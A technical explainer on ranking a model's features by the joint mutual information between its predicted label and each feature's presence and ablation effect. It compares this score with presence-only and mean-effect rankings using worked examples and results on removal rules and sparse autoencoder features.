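# Ranking features by the mutual information between a model's prediction and each feature's presence and effect

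## The prediction, the feature's presence and its effect

In explainable AI, feature importance methods score the features of a machine-learning model's input, or of its internal activations, by how much they matter to the model's output. Many of these methods measure either how often a feature occurs with a given output or how much the output changes when the feature is removed. The joint mutual information I(Y; Z, Δ) combines both. It measures, in bits, how much information a feature's presence Z and its effect Δ together provide about the label Y that the model predicts. The ranking sorts features by this value.

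One example is a classifier that reads short film reviews, computes the probability that each is positive, and labels a review positive if its probability exceeds one half. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) trained several such classifiers on a public collection of labelled reviews. The features are words or phrases, such as "great".

The prediction Y is the label the model outputs, whether or not it is correct. One of Kim and colleagues' networks had a test accuracy of 77.5%, so it mislabeled more than a fifth of the test reviews. Suppose a model labels every review that names a certain director positive, while real reviewers like and dislike that director's films equally often. The name then carries information about Y but none about the true label, so a ranking built on true labels would miss the flaw. *Explaining by Removing*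 (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey that unifies 26 explanation methods, distinguishes methods that explain a model's prediction from those that explain its loss, the penalty for missing the true label. Loss is the better target for finding which features make a model accurate, but this ranking uses the prediction because its purpose is to find which features go with the model's answers.

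The presence Z is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in the review and 0 if not. A ranking over thousands of reviews needs features that recur, so "great" counts as one feature wherever it appears, whereas many text methods score a single word position in a single sentence. If "great" occurs twice in a review, Z is still 1 and ablation removes both copies.

Covert and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Y, Z and Δ each have a value for every review, but I(Y; Z, Δ) is defined only for a distribution of reviews, so the ranking is global. A word can dominate one prediction and still rank low because few reviews contain it. The ranking also depends on which reviews are used, so the same classifier could rank words differently on restaurant reviews.

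The definitions also apply to images and internal activations. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe how to find a concept such as stripes inside an image classifier. One collects a layer's activations for pictures with and without stripes, fits a linear boundary between the two groups, and takes the direction perpendicular to it. Z can then be 1 for images whose activations fall on the striped side of the boundary. Yeh and colleagues point out that any method for scoring input features also works on concepts if one treats the concepts as the features.

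A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Here a feature is present (Z = 1) when its activation is above zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off one SAE feature that was present raised that probability to 0.403, so the feature's effect on the probability of "Turkish" was 0.349 − 0.403 = −0.054.

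### Measuring the effect

In general, for an input x that contains the feature,

Δ = s(x) − s(x without the feature),

where s is the model's score for one class, chosen in advance and kept the same for every input. Where the feature is absent, Δ is 0. With s as the probability of "positive", a word whose removal lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 has an effect of +0.3, and a word such as "dull", whose removal raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, has an effect of −0.3.

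Much of the literature uses the score of the predicted class, including *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) and *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents. That is reasonable for explaining one prediction. But "dull" in a negative review would then also score +0.3, so the sign would no longer indicate a class. Worse, the class being scored would change whenever Y changed, so Δ would depend on Y by definition.

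The measured effect also depends on the scale of s. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, log₂(p/(1−p)), in place of the probability p. Rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.89 to 0.99 are equal in probability, but in log-odds the first is about 0.6 and the second about 3.6. Either scale can show changes too small to flip the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports suppressing eight selected SAE features in an image classifier, one at a time. The scores changed slightly and no label flipped, so counting flips would have given every feature an effect of zero.

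### Ways of removing a feature

Most models need all their inputs, so it isn't obvious what a prediction "without the feature" means. In Covert and colleagues' framework, a removal rule extends the model f to a function F that accepts any subset S of the features. F must equal f when no features are missing, and it must not depend on the values of the removed features. Blurring part of an image breaks the second condition because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible after blurring.

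Most work on text removes a word by one of three rules. Deletion drops the word and closes the gap, which often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. A baseline rule replaces the word with a fixed value r, such as a padding token or a vector of zeros, so that F(x_S) = f(x_S, r). An averaging rule averages the model's output over plausible replacements given the rest of the input, F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Covert and colleagues argue that only the averaging rule agrees with the standard axioms of probability.

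The choice can greatly change the effect. Kim and colleagues' classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. The feature to remove is the comma after "clearly", which should matter very little.

| What replaces the comma | Probability of "positive" | Δ as probability | Δ in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 0.890 | 0.089 | 2.53 |
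| "a" | 0.977 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 0.522 | 5.79 |

Replacing the comma with the padding token makes it look dozens of times as important as replacing it with the word "a" does. Averaging weights each replacement by the likelihood that BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, assigns to it in that position. "Not" has a likelihood of 0.002, so it lowers the average by only about 0.001. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral had an average score of 0.053 under averaging and 0.175 under the padding token.

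Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution inputs. A sentence with a padding token in the middle resembles nothing in the training data, and the model's confidence drops for that reason alone. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on single words, where a word is "removed" by replacing it with a mask token. The model never saw that token during training, so its output there, and therefore every measured effect, depends largely on its initialization and random seed. They also removed random words from inputs in five different ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they masked the word or blocked attention to it. On film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Training on inputs with missing words nearly erased the differences between the five methods and lowered accuracy by 0.7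 points on average, but this produces a new model, so it cannot help with one already in use.

The distortion can also favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier whose prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) reports that explanations of a model that detects floods in radar images sometimes contradicted each other when the replacement values and patch shapes were varied.

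*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging also has a problem. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.979. Averaging therefore puts the same word back almost every time, so the effect is close to zero regardless of how the classifier uses the word. The effect stayed close to zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final weights. They also explain why averaging had looked better in earlier tests, which remove the highest-scoring words and track how fast the model's confidence falls. Plain deletion did better than averaging when the test deleted words, but averaging did better when the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions. On four other measures, they found no evidence that averaging was better.

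It is hard to identify the best removal rule from benchmark results. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 methods and found occlusion, which slides a baseline patch over the input, the most faithful overall. But their faithfulness tests used the same baselines as the explanations, so part of occlusion's lead may come from that match. For a ranking by I(Y; Z, Δ), it is best to treat the removal rule as part of the definition of Δ. Mask tokens are a defensible default for a model trained with them. A feature's rank is suspect if it drops sharply under a second rule.

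With SAE features, zero ablation sets the activation to zero and mean ablation sets it to a reference average. Zero ablation doesn't change an inactive feature, so Δ = 0 wherever Z = 0. Mean ablation switches inactive features on slightly, and the convention discards the resulting changes. With either method, a large effect can come from the way one SAE happened to divide up the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked SAE features by how much zeroing each one raised the model's prediction error. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Groups of features had jointly reconstructed one dominant direction in the activations while their remaining parts cancelled out, and zeroing one feature broke the cancellation.

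### Effects without ablation

Ablation requires at least one extra run of the model per feature. Gradient times activation multiplies each feature's activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation, and a single backward pass covers all features. For a linear model with a zero baseline, it equals the ablation effect, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that both methods are then optimal under a deletion test. A noise baseline changes which methods are optimal. In language models, gradient times activation approximates the ablation effect, and Guo and colleagues found that it got the sign right in 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect.

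Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. They average the change in score from adding the feature to each subset of the other features, weighted so that every order of adding features counts equally. Covert and colleagues explain that Shapley values are the only attributions with a certain set of desirable properties. A 20-word review has about a million subsets, so practitioners sample the subsets, and they still need a rule for removing the words left out of each one.

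### Entropy and information in bits

*Information Theory and Statistics* (Commenges, 2015) defines the quantities used to compute a score from Y, Z and Δ. Suppose "great" occurs in half of all reviews, and the classifier labels three quarters of the reviews with "great" positive and one quarter of those without it. It then labels half of all reviews positive.

- Entropy is the average uncertainty about the label: H(Y) = Σ P(y) log₂(1/P(y)). With two equally common labels it is 1 bit.
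- Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows Z: H(Y | Z) = Σ P(z) H(Y | Z = z). Both groups of reviews split three to one, so it is 0.811 bits.
- Mutual information is the reduction: I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z). Here it is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.
- Conditional mutual information is the further reduction from Δ for someone who already knows Z: I(Y; Δ | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, Δ). If Δ exceeds 0.1 in exactly those reviews with "great" that the model labels positive, it settles the label for half of all reviews and adds 0.406 bits.
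- Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution P lies from a reference Q: D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)). For P = (¾, ¼) and Q = (½, ½) it is 0.189 bits.

The last figure matches the mutual information because I(Y; Z) is the average divergence of each group's label distribution from the overall one, and both groups here diverge by the same amount. Sridhar and colleagues instead use the divergence to compare how often a model predicts each class on ablated and on intact inputs. By the chain rule, the mutual information and the conditional mutual information add up to the joint information I(Y; Z, Δ), about 0.59 bits in this example.

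Conditional entropy is an average, so a particular observation can increase uncertainty even when the average falls. Commenges imagines a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engine fire. A fire causes a crash half the time, and the plane lands safely in all other cases. The entropy of "crash or no crash" is about 0.006 bits. It rises to 1 bit for a passenger who sees flames, but the average over all flights, given whether there is a fire, falls to 0.001 bits.

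Mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on their size. If a removal rule shifted Δ by the same amount in every review that contains a word, the word's joint information would not change, but a shift that varied between reviews could change it. Moving from probabilities to log-odds can also change it, because equal differences on one scale are unequal on the other.

Because uncertainty about a label cannot fall below zero, no feature can supply more than H(Y) bits about it, even if Δ can take infinitely many values. H(Y) is at most 1 bit with two classes, and at most 4 bits with the 16 document types in one of Saifullah and colleagues' datasets. It is lower when the classes are unevenly split. If a classifier labels 90% of reviews positive, H(Y) is 0.469 bits, so a feature that scores 0.4 bits removes about 85% of the uncertainty, compared with 40% if the labels were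 evenly split. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so any such figure is an estimate from a sample, often a lower bound.

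## Two simpler rankings: by presence alone and by size of effect

A ranking by presence alone sorts features by the presence information I(Y; Z). Sorting them by effect alone, using an average of Δ (usually of its absolute value), often gives a different order.

### Presence information

People rank features by presence to anticipate a model's answers. If knowing that a review contains "dull" makes the model's label easier to guess, the word counts as important, whatever happens inside the model. For input features, you can compute the score from just a list of inputs and the labels the model gave them, so you don't need to be able to run the model or choose a rule for removing features.

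Suppose a classifier labels half of 1,000 reviews negative, and 100 of the reviews contain "dull".

| | Labelled negative | Labelled positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| "dull" absent | 410 | 490 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Presence information compares each cell with the share of reviews it would hold if word and label were independent:

I(Y; Z) = Σ P(y, z) log₂ [P(y, z) / (P(y) P(z))].

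If the word and the label were independent, 5% of reviews would contain "dull" and have a negative label. The actual share is 9%, so this cell contributes 0.09 × log₂(0.09/0.05) = 0.076 bits. The other three cells contribute −0.023, −0.055 and 0.060, for a total of 0.058 bits. Swapping the two label columns would give the same total, so one has to look at the table to see which label the word goes with.

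The formula also accounts for frequency. A word that occurs in only 10 reviews supplies 0.010 bits, about a sixth as much as "dull", even though all 10 reviews are negative. A word that occurs in every review supplies 0 bits.

Presence can be a useful guide even when labels are rare. In *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It*, Saha Roy, Wallace and Aslam (2024) train models to assign labels from lists of thousands, such as diagnosis codes for hospital notes. For each label, they rank words by the mutual information between the word's occurrence and the label, and train an attention layer to favour the top words before the main training begins. In one test, they trained only on common labels and tested on rare ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 6.9–8.1% with this initial step and 0.5–1.1% without it. But Y here is the true label rather than the model's prediction, so the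 result is evidence that presence finds useful words in the data, but doesn't show which words any particular model uses.

### Presence information in SAE steering

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, designs such vectors from the presence of SAE features. A text is drawn from dataset A or B with equal probability. X is the dataset it came from, and Z is 1 if a given feature fires on the text and 0 otherwise. The feature's score, I(X; Z), is the mutual information between its presence and the dataset label, not the model's prediction.

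Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the feature fires on each dataset, and let m be their average. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X). Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability p gives

I(X; Z) = h(m) − ½h(p_A) − ½h(p_B).

This is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Ber(p_A) and Ber(p_B), where Ber(p) is the Bernoulli distribution of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which here is Ber(m). The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Ber(p) from Ber(m) is −p log₂ m − (1 − p) log₂(1 − m) − h(p). Averaging over the two datasets replaces p with m in the first two terms, which then add up to h(m), so the result is h(m) − (h(p_A) + h(p_B))/2, as above.

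The same formula gives I(Y; Z) if the two datasets are the reviews a model labels negative and those it labels positive, provided the groups are equally large. If they aren't, each group's share of the reviews replaces the weight of ½. "Dull" occurs in 18% of the negative reviews and 2% of the positive ones, so its score is 0.469 − 0.411 = 0.058 bits, as in the table. The score depends on more than the gap between the two rates, since rates of 58% and 42% are also 16 points apart but give only 0.019 bits.

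Morise sums this score over all features to measure how far a model's firing pattern is from that of a target dataset. It then chooses features one at a time, based on how much steering along each would reduce the sum. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote questions about debate topics. The prompt did not specify which of seven kinds of question to write, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives, so only the steering vector could select the kind. A second language model judged 200 samples. At the best steering strength, the share of questions of the intended kind was over 90% for four kinds, about 70% for two and about 60% for one. An earlier SAE-based method did better on only one kind. Stronger steering made the questions less fluent.

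In Gemma-2-9B, steering at one layer produced the intended kind 92.5% of the time for questions about scope, compared with 25.5% for an explicit instruction in the prompt. For questions about criteria, the instruction did better, at 97.5% compared with 80% for steering.

These results support the summed divergence as a target for steering more than they support I(X; Z) as a ranking of features, because the method doesn't pick the features with the highest individual scores. In a safety experiment, for example, Morise compared harmful with harmless responses and steered Llama towards the harmless ones on 100 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The earlier method chose features whose activity differed sharply between the datasets. Morise's features were scattered across the whole range of firing rates and produced the highest overall safety scores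 of the steering methods. Only four of the ten most influential fired on safety-related content or on wording that signals compliance or refusal, while the other six fired on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing".

### Mean absolute and mean signed effect

People who rank features by effect think an explanation should describe what the model does with its input, which they test by changing the input. If removing a word leaves the output the same, they don't consider the word a reason for the label, even if the two appear together.

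*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports an experiment that applied this approach to a classifier separating spam from genuine reviews of toys. The ranking placed "small" among the top words for genuine reviews. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to every spam review reduced accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small".

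Two averages turn the effects on n inputs into one score:

mean absolute effect = (1/n) Σ |Δᵢ|, mean signed effect = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ.

If a word raises the score by 0.2 in half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest, its mean signed effect is 0 but its mean absolute effect is 0.2. *φ-Table* (2025) ranks features by mean absolute Shapley value because a feature can be important to a model without consistently pushing its output in one direction. Absolute values drop the sign, so direction needs its own statistic. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score chatbot answers, reports the mean absolute value with separate measures of direction and of the feature's rank within each sample.

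SHAP, a popular software package for explaining models, ranks features by mean absolute Shapley value by default. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used such tools, and all ten relied on this kind of ranking somewhere in their work. They used it to check that the top features looked reasonable, to decide which features to study closely, and to explain models to other people. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) calls the practice a heuristic, because SHAP was built to explain single predictions.

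Some of the developers complained that the average misses rare features with a large influence. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on data from 14,407 people. Abnormal values on many medical tests had large effects for a few people and almost none for everyone else, so the tests ranked low. Because an average mixes the size of an effect with how common it is, the paper recommends plotting every person's effect as a dot, which is practical for 79 features but hardly for thousands.

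Okeson and colleagues suggest ranking features by several statistics, including the range between a feature's largest and smallest effect. They showed four such rankings to seven developers, who became less sure they understood the model because they noticed more of its complications. The developers also worried about how long it would take to compare the rankings.

### Averaging over all inputs or only where the feature occurs

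Since Δ is 0 wherever a feature is absent, the two ways of averaging differ by a factor equal to the feature's frequency:

E|Δ| = P(Z = 1) × E[ |Δ| given Z = 1 ].

The choice can reverse a ranking. In the following example, "the" occurs equally often with both labels, and its small effect comes only from the removal rule. The word "dullard" occurs in a single negative review.

| Word | Reviews with the word, of 1,000 | Mean absolute effect where it occurs | Mean absolute effect over all reviews | Presence information (bits) |
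|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 900 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0 |
| "dull" | 100 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| "dullard" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |

The average over all reviews puts "the" first, and the average over occurrences puts "dullard" first. Only presence information puts "dull" first.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, explain the assumption behind each choice. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. Its global score for a feature is the square root of the feature's summed absolute effects, which gives the same order as the average over all inputs. Ranking by this score assumes that features matter more if they occur more often, so words like "the" and "and" rank highly. Averaging over occurrences instead assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs, so a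 word that is decisive for one class ranks lower if it also occurs in unrelated documents.

For some uses, the average over occurrences is the natural choice. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) wanted phrases that reliably go with one label, so they scored each phrase by its average contribution where it occurs. They then built a classifier that gives each review the label of the highest-ranked phrase it contains. With phrases such as "worst customer service ever", it labelled 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the original network. A rare phrase does little harm in such a list because it can affect only the few reviews that contain it.

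Rare words are a serious problem when compiling a short list of the most important words. Mor and colleagues measured effects with Anchor, an algorithm that holds one word in place while randomly replacing others. An occurrence of a word is an "anchor" if the model almost always keeps its label. This is the reverse of ablation, but the problem of combining scores is the same. For genuine toy reviews, adding up anchors gave a list that began "not", "but", "it", "the". Dividing by the number of occurrences gave "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths", because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score.

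Their correction treats anchors as noisy. It assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α and otherwise looks like a random draw from the non-anchor words. With α = ½, the value they used, a word's estimated score is

2 × (its share of all anchors) − (its share of all non-anchors).

Suppose "the" accounts for 3% of anchors and 5% of non-anchors, while "broke" accounts for 2% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors. Then "the" scores 0.01 and "broke" scores 0.039. A word that occurs once scores close to 0 because its share of all anchors is tiny. In a collection of tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" was among the top 20 words by total anchors but fell to about 750th after the correction. The corrected list for toy reviews included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", though "not", "but" and "it" also remained.

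Mor and colleagues tested each ranking by removing its top 20 words from all documents and measuring the drop in the model's probability for the class. Dividing by occurrences did worst among the effect rankings. The plain total did about as well as the corrected score, so the argument for preferring the corrected score depends on reading the word lists. The corrected score also beat a presence-only score, which is the fraction of the documents containing a word that are assigned to the class by the model. A word seen only once gets the maximum presence-only score if the model assigns its document to the class, so the comparison doesn't show how I(Y; Z) would have done.

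Van der Linden and colleagues had found that the average over occurrences worked best of their options for two-class problems. The difference in tests probably explains the conflict. Their test removed the highest-ranked words within each document, so a rare word counted wherever it appeared. Removing a fixed list of 20 rare words leaves most documents unchanged.

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed a score that lowers a word's rank if its effects are spread over documents with many different predicted labels. It multiplies LIME's global score by a weight between 0 and 1, based on the entropy of the word's importance across labels. This score comes closer than the other averages to measuring whether a word's effect is associated with the prediction. The weighting made little difference in Mor and colleagues' data, because few words were anchors for more than one class.

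Effects can also vary with context within one class. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) groups utterances by their function in the conversation before combining effects. In every setting, the resulting lists did better on removal tests than lists for the whole dataset.

The two views also differ in computing time. Counting words takes seconds, while Anchor's released code took almost two days on 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues' shortcuts made Anchor's computation up to 30 times faster.

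### Unstable rankings of SAE features

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 SAE features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second training run. Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in other models. In the five worst-affected models, including GPT-2, the average number of unmatched features ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19–27 for 50 features chosen at random. They counted a feature as matched if the second SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

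The direction that groups of features jointly reconstruct dominates because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. In the middle layers of these models, they concentrate most of the variance in that direction, the first principal component (PC1). The usual training objective limits only the number of active features, so several partly aligned features can reproduce PC1 as well as one can. Suppose two features contribute (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), where the first coordinate lies along PC1. Their sum is (2, 0), the correct reconstruction. Zeroing the second feature leaves (1, 0.5), and the 0.5 it had cancelled disrupts the model. Another training run would divide the same direction differently among its features.

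Two experiments by Delisle and Tan support this account. Removing only the part of each top feature outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in four models. Adding a penalty on activation size, which favours features that line up with PC1, raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%.

The proposed correction subtracts PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced reconstruction error outside PC1 by up to 33.9%. For an existing SAE, one can instead leave features with more than a slight alignment to PC1 out of the ranking. This excluded under 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the original top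 50's apparent importance had come from the artefact.

The corrected rankings were also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and altered them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original rankings in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the PC1-aligned features, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively.

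The problem doesn't affect every model or every method. In two Gemma models, where PC1 holds 70–78% of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had matches without any correction. Removing a feature by replacing its activation with another of its nonzero values, instead of with zero, gave matches for 83% of the top 50 in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Selecting features by mutual information seems less affected. When Delisle and Tan classified texts using the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the true label, the correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They did not report whether those 20 features recur across runs.

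### What each ranking misses

Presence information does not measure whether the model uses the feature. If reviewers who write "dull" usually also write "boring", and the classifier responds only to "boring", then removing "dull" has an effect of 0 in every review, but "dull" still scores 0.058 bits.

An average effect over occurrences ignores how often the feature occurs. Averaging over all inputs accounts for frequency, but neither average shows whether the effect depends on the model's decision. Suppose "film" and "surprising" each occur in half of all reviews, equally often with both labels. "Film" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.1 wherever it occurs. "Surprising" raises it by 0.1 in the reviews that the model labels positive and lowers it by 0.1 in those it labels negative. Both words have a mean absolute effect of 0.05 over all reviews and a presence information of 0. The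 mean signed effect ranks "film" first, with 0.05 against 0, even though only the effect of "surprising" differs between the labels. Its sign matches the model's label in every review that contains the word.

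## Joint information and how the chain rule splits it

To rank "surprising" above "film", a score has to take account of how a word's effect varies with the label. The joint information does so by using Y, Z and Δ together:

I(Y; Z, Δ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z, Δ).

The last term is the average uncertainty about the label that remains when we know both the word's presence and its effect. "Surprising" occurs in half of all reviews, and its effect determines the label in each of those, so it scores 0.5 bits, while "film" scores 0.

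The main argument for this score is that it measures occurrence and effect in the same unit, with no weights to choose. A feature can score highly because it occurs mostly with one label, because its effect differs between labels, or for both reasons.

A simpler way to combine frequency and effect is to multiply them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, selects internal features by the product of how often a feature fires and an effect size. This effect size is the difference in the feature's activation between episodes with and without a concept, not a change in the model's output. If the effect size were instead the average size of Δ, the product would be the mean absolute effect over all inputs, which doesn't involve the label. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, propose a "presence-adjusted global value" for binary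 features, which they find more consistent with local intuitions than the usual average.

Earlier work has also used mutual information with a model's output as a score. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that compares the high-level features in an explanation with the model's output. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) estimates the mutual information between a set of on/off concept switches and a black-box model's output, which corresponds to presence information for several concepts at once.

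The definition uses only entropies of Y, which has a finite number of labels, so it works even if Δ can take any value. One averages the uncertainty about the label over the values of Z and Δ that occur. Starting from the entropy of Δ would be riskier because differential entropy, the version for continuous variables, depends on how one parameterizes the variable, as Sporring (2026) warns in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*. For example, doubling every value adds 1 bit. Δ also lacks the ordinary probability density that differential entropy requires, because it is exactly 0 wherever the feature is absent.

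### Presence first

To separate the contribution of presence, add and subtract H(Y | Z):

I(Y; Z, Δ) = [H(Y) − H(Y | Z)] + [H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, Δ)]

= I(Y; Z) + I(Y; Δ | Z).

The chain rule for mutual information splits a feature's joint information into its presence information, the first bracket, and its conditional effect information, the second. Neither term can be negative, so the joint information is never less than the presence information.

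The second term is an average over texts without the feature and texts with it:

I(Y; Δ | Z) = P(Z = 0) · I(Y; Δ | Z = 0) + P(Z = 1) · I(Y; Δ | Z = 1).

Where the feature is absent, Δ is always 0, and a constant provides no information. The first part therefore vanishes, leaving

I(Y; Z, Δ) = I(Y; Z) + P(Z = 1) · I(Y; Δ | Z = 1).

So the effect adds information only in texts that contain the feature, in proportion to how common those texts are. With two classes, the effect of a feature present in 1% of texts can add at most 0.01 bits. If the labels are evenly split, the feature's total is also limited to about 0.01 bits, however decisive the feature is where it occurs. Most SAE features fire rarely, so their scores are likely to be small and close together.

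The same algebra appears in work on brain implants and scanners that turn neural activity into words. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) split the information between the word a user intends and the word the system outputs into two terms. One term is the information about whether the intended word is in the system's vocabulary. The other is the probability that it is in the vocabulary, multiplied by the information the output then gives about which word was intended.

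In one example from Jayalath and colleagues, a user may intend any of 1,000 equally likely words, and the system decodes 50 of them perfectly. The second term is 0.05 × log₂ 50 = 0.28 bits. The first term is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability 5%, which is 0.29 bits, so including it would roughly double the total. They leave it out because knowing that a word is in the vocabulary doesn't identify the word.

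That reason doesn't apply to features, because the aim here is to learn about the label and I(Y; Z) is information about it. Someone interested only in what the effect adds can still rank features by the second term alone.

### Four features compared

Suppose a model labels 500 of 1,000 texts positive, and each of four features occurs in 400 texts. The effects below are changes in the log-odds of "positive".

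| Feature | Labelled positive, of the 400 texts with it | Effect where present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | +3 in 250 texts (240 positive), +1 in 150 texts (60 positive) |
| 2 | 200 | +2 in 200 texts (180 positive), −2 in 200 texts (20 positive) |
| 3 | 340 | 0 in every text |
| 4 | 200 | +4 in every text |

Both terms contribute to feature 1's joint information. Three quarters of the texts with it are positive, which leaves an entropy of 0.811 bits. One third of the 600 texts without it are positive, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.875 bits, so the presence information is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125 bits.

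When the feature's effect is strong, 96% of texts are positive and the entropy is 0.242 bits. When the effect is weak, 40% are positive and the entropy is 0.971 bits. Knowing the effect therefore lowers the average entropy across the 400 texts with the feature from 0.811 to 0.516 bits. Multiplying this reduction by 0.4 gives 0.118 bits of conditional effect information, which brings the joint information to 0.243 bits.

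The presence of feature 2 gives no information about the label, since half the texts are positive with or without it. But 90% of texts are positive when it raises the score, and 10% are when it lowers the score. The label's entropy is 0.469 bits in both cases, so the effect contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.469) = 0.212 bits.

Feature 3 is the reverse. Of the texts with this feature, 85% are positive, compared with 27% of those without it, so its presence provides 0.254 bits. Its effect is always 0, so the effect adds no information. Feature 4 has the largest effect, but neither its presence nor its effect differs between the labels, so it scores 0.

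| Feature | Presence information | Conditional effect information | Joint information | Mean absolute effect over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.243 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0 | 0.254 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The joint information ranks the features 3, 1, 2, 4. Mean absolute effect swaps features 3 and 4, giving 4, 1, 2, 3. Averaging only over occurrences would give the same order as mean absolute effect, because all four features are equally common. Presence information also ranks feature 3 first and feature 1 second, but it is zero for both features 2 and 4.

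Compared with presence alone, the joint score detects feature 2 and nearly doubles the score of feature 1. Compared with mean absolute effect, it replaces feature 4 at the top with feature 3, even though removing feature 3 never changes the score. As Guo and colleagues warn about SAE features, a stronger observational signal does not necessarily mean a larger effect when one intervenes.

Feature 3's lead over feature 1 is also fragile. If 330 of feature 3's texts were positive instead of 340, with the overall split unchanged, it would score 0.216 bits and fall to second place. Ranking by conditional effect information alone would put feature 2 first and feature 1 second, with features 3 and 4 tied at zero.

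Counting texts was enough to compute these scores because each effect takes at most two values. Measured effects rarely repeat exactly, so in practice one has to estimate how the label depends on Δ.

### Effect first

The chain rule also works in the other order:

I(Y; Z, Δ) = I(Y; Δ) + I(Y; Z | Δ).

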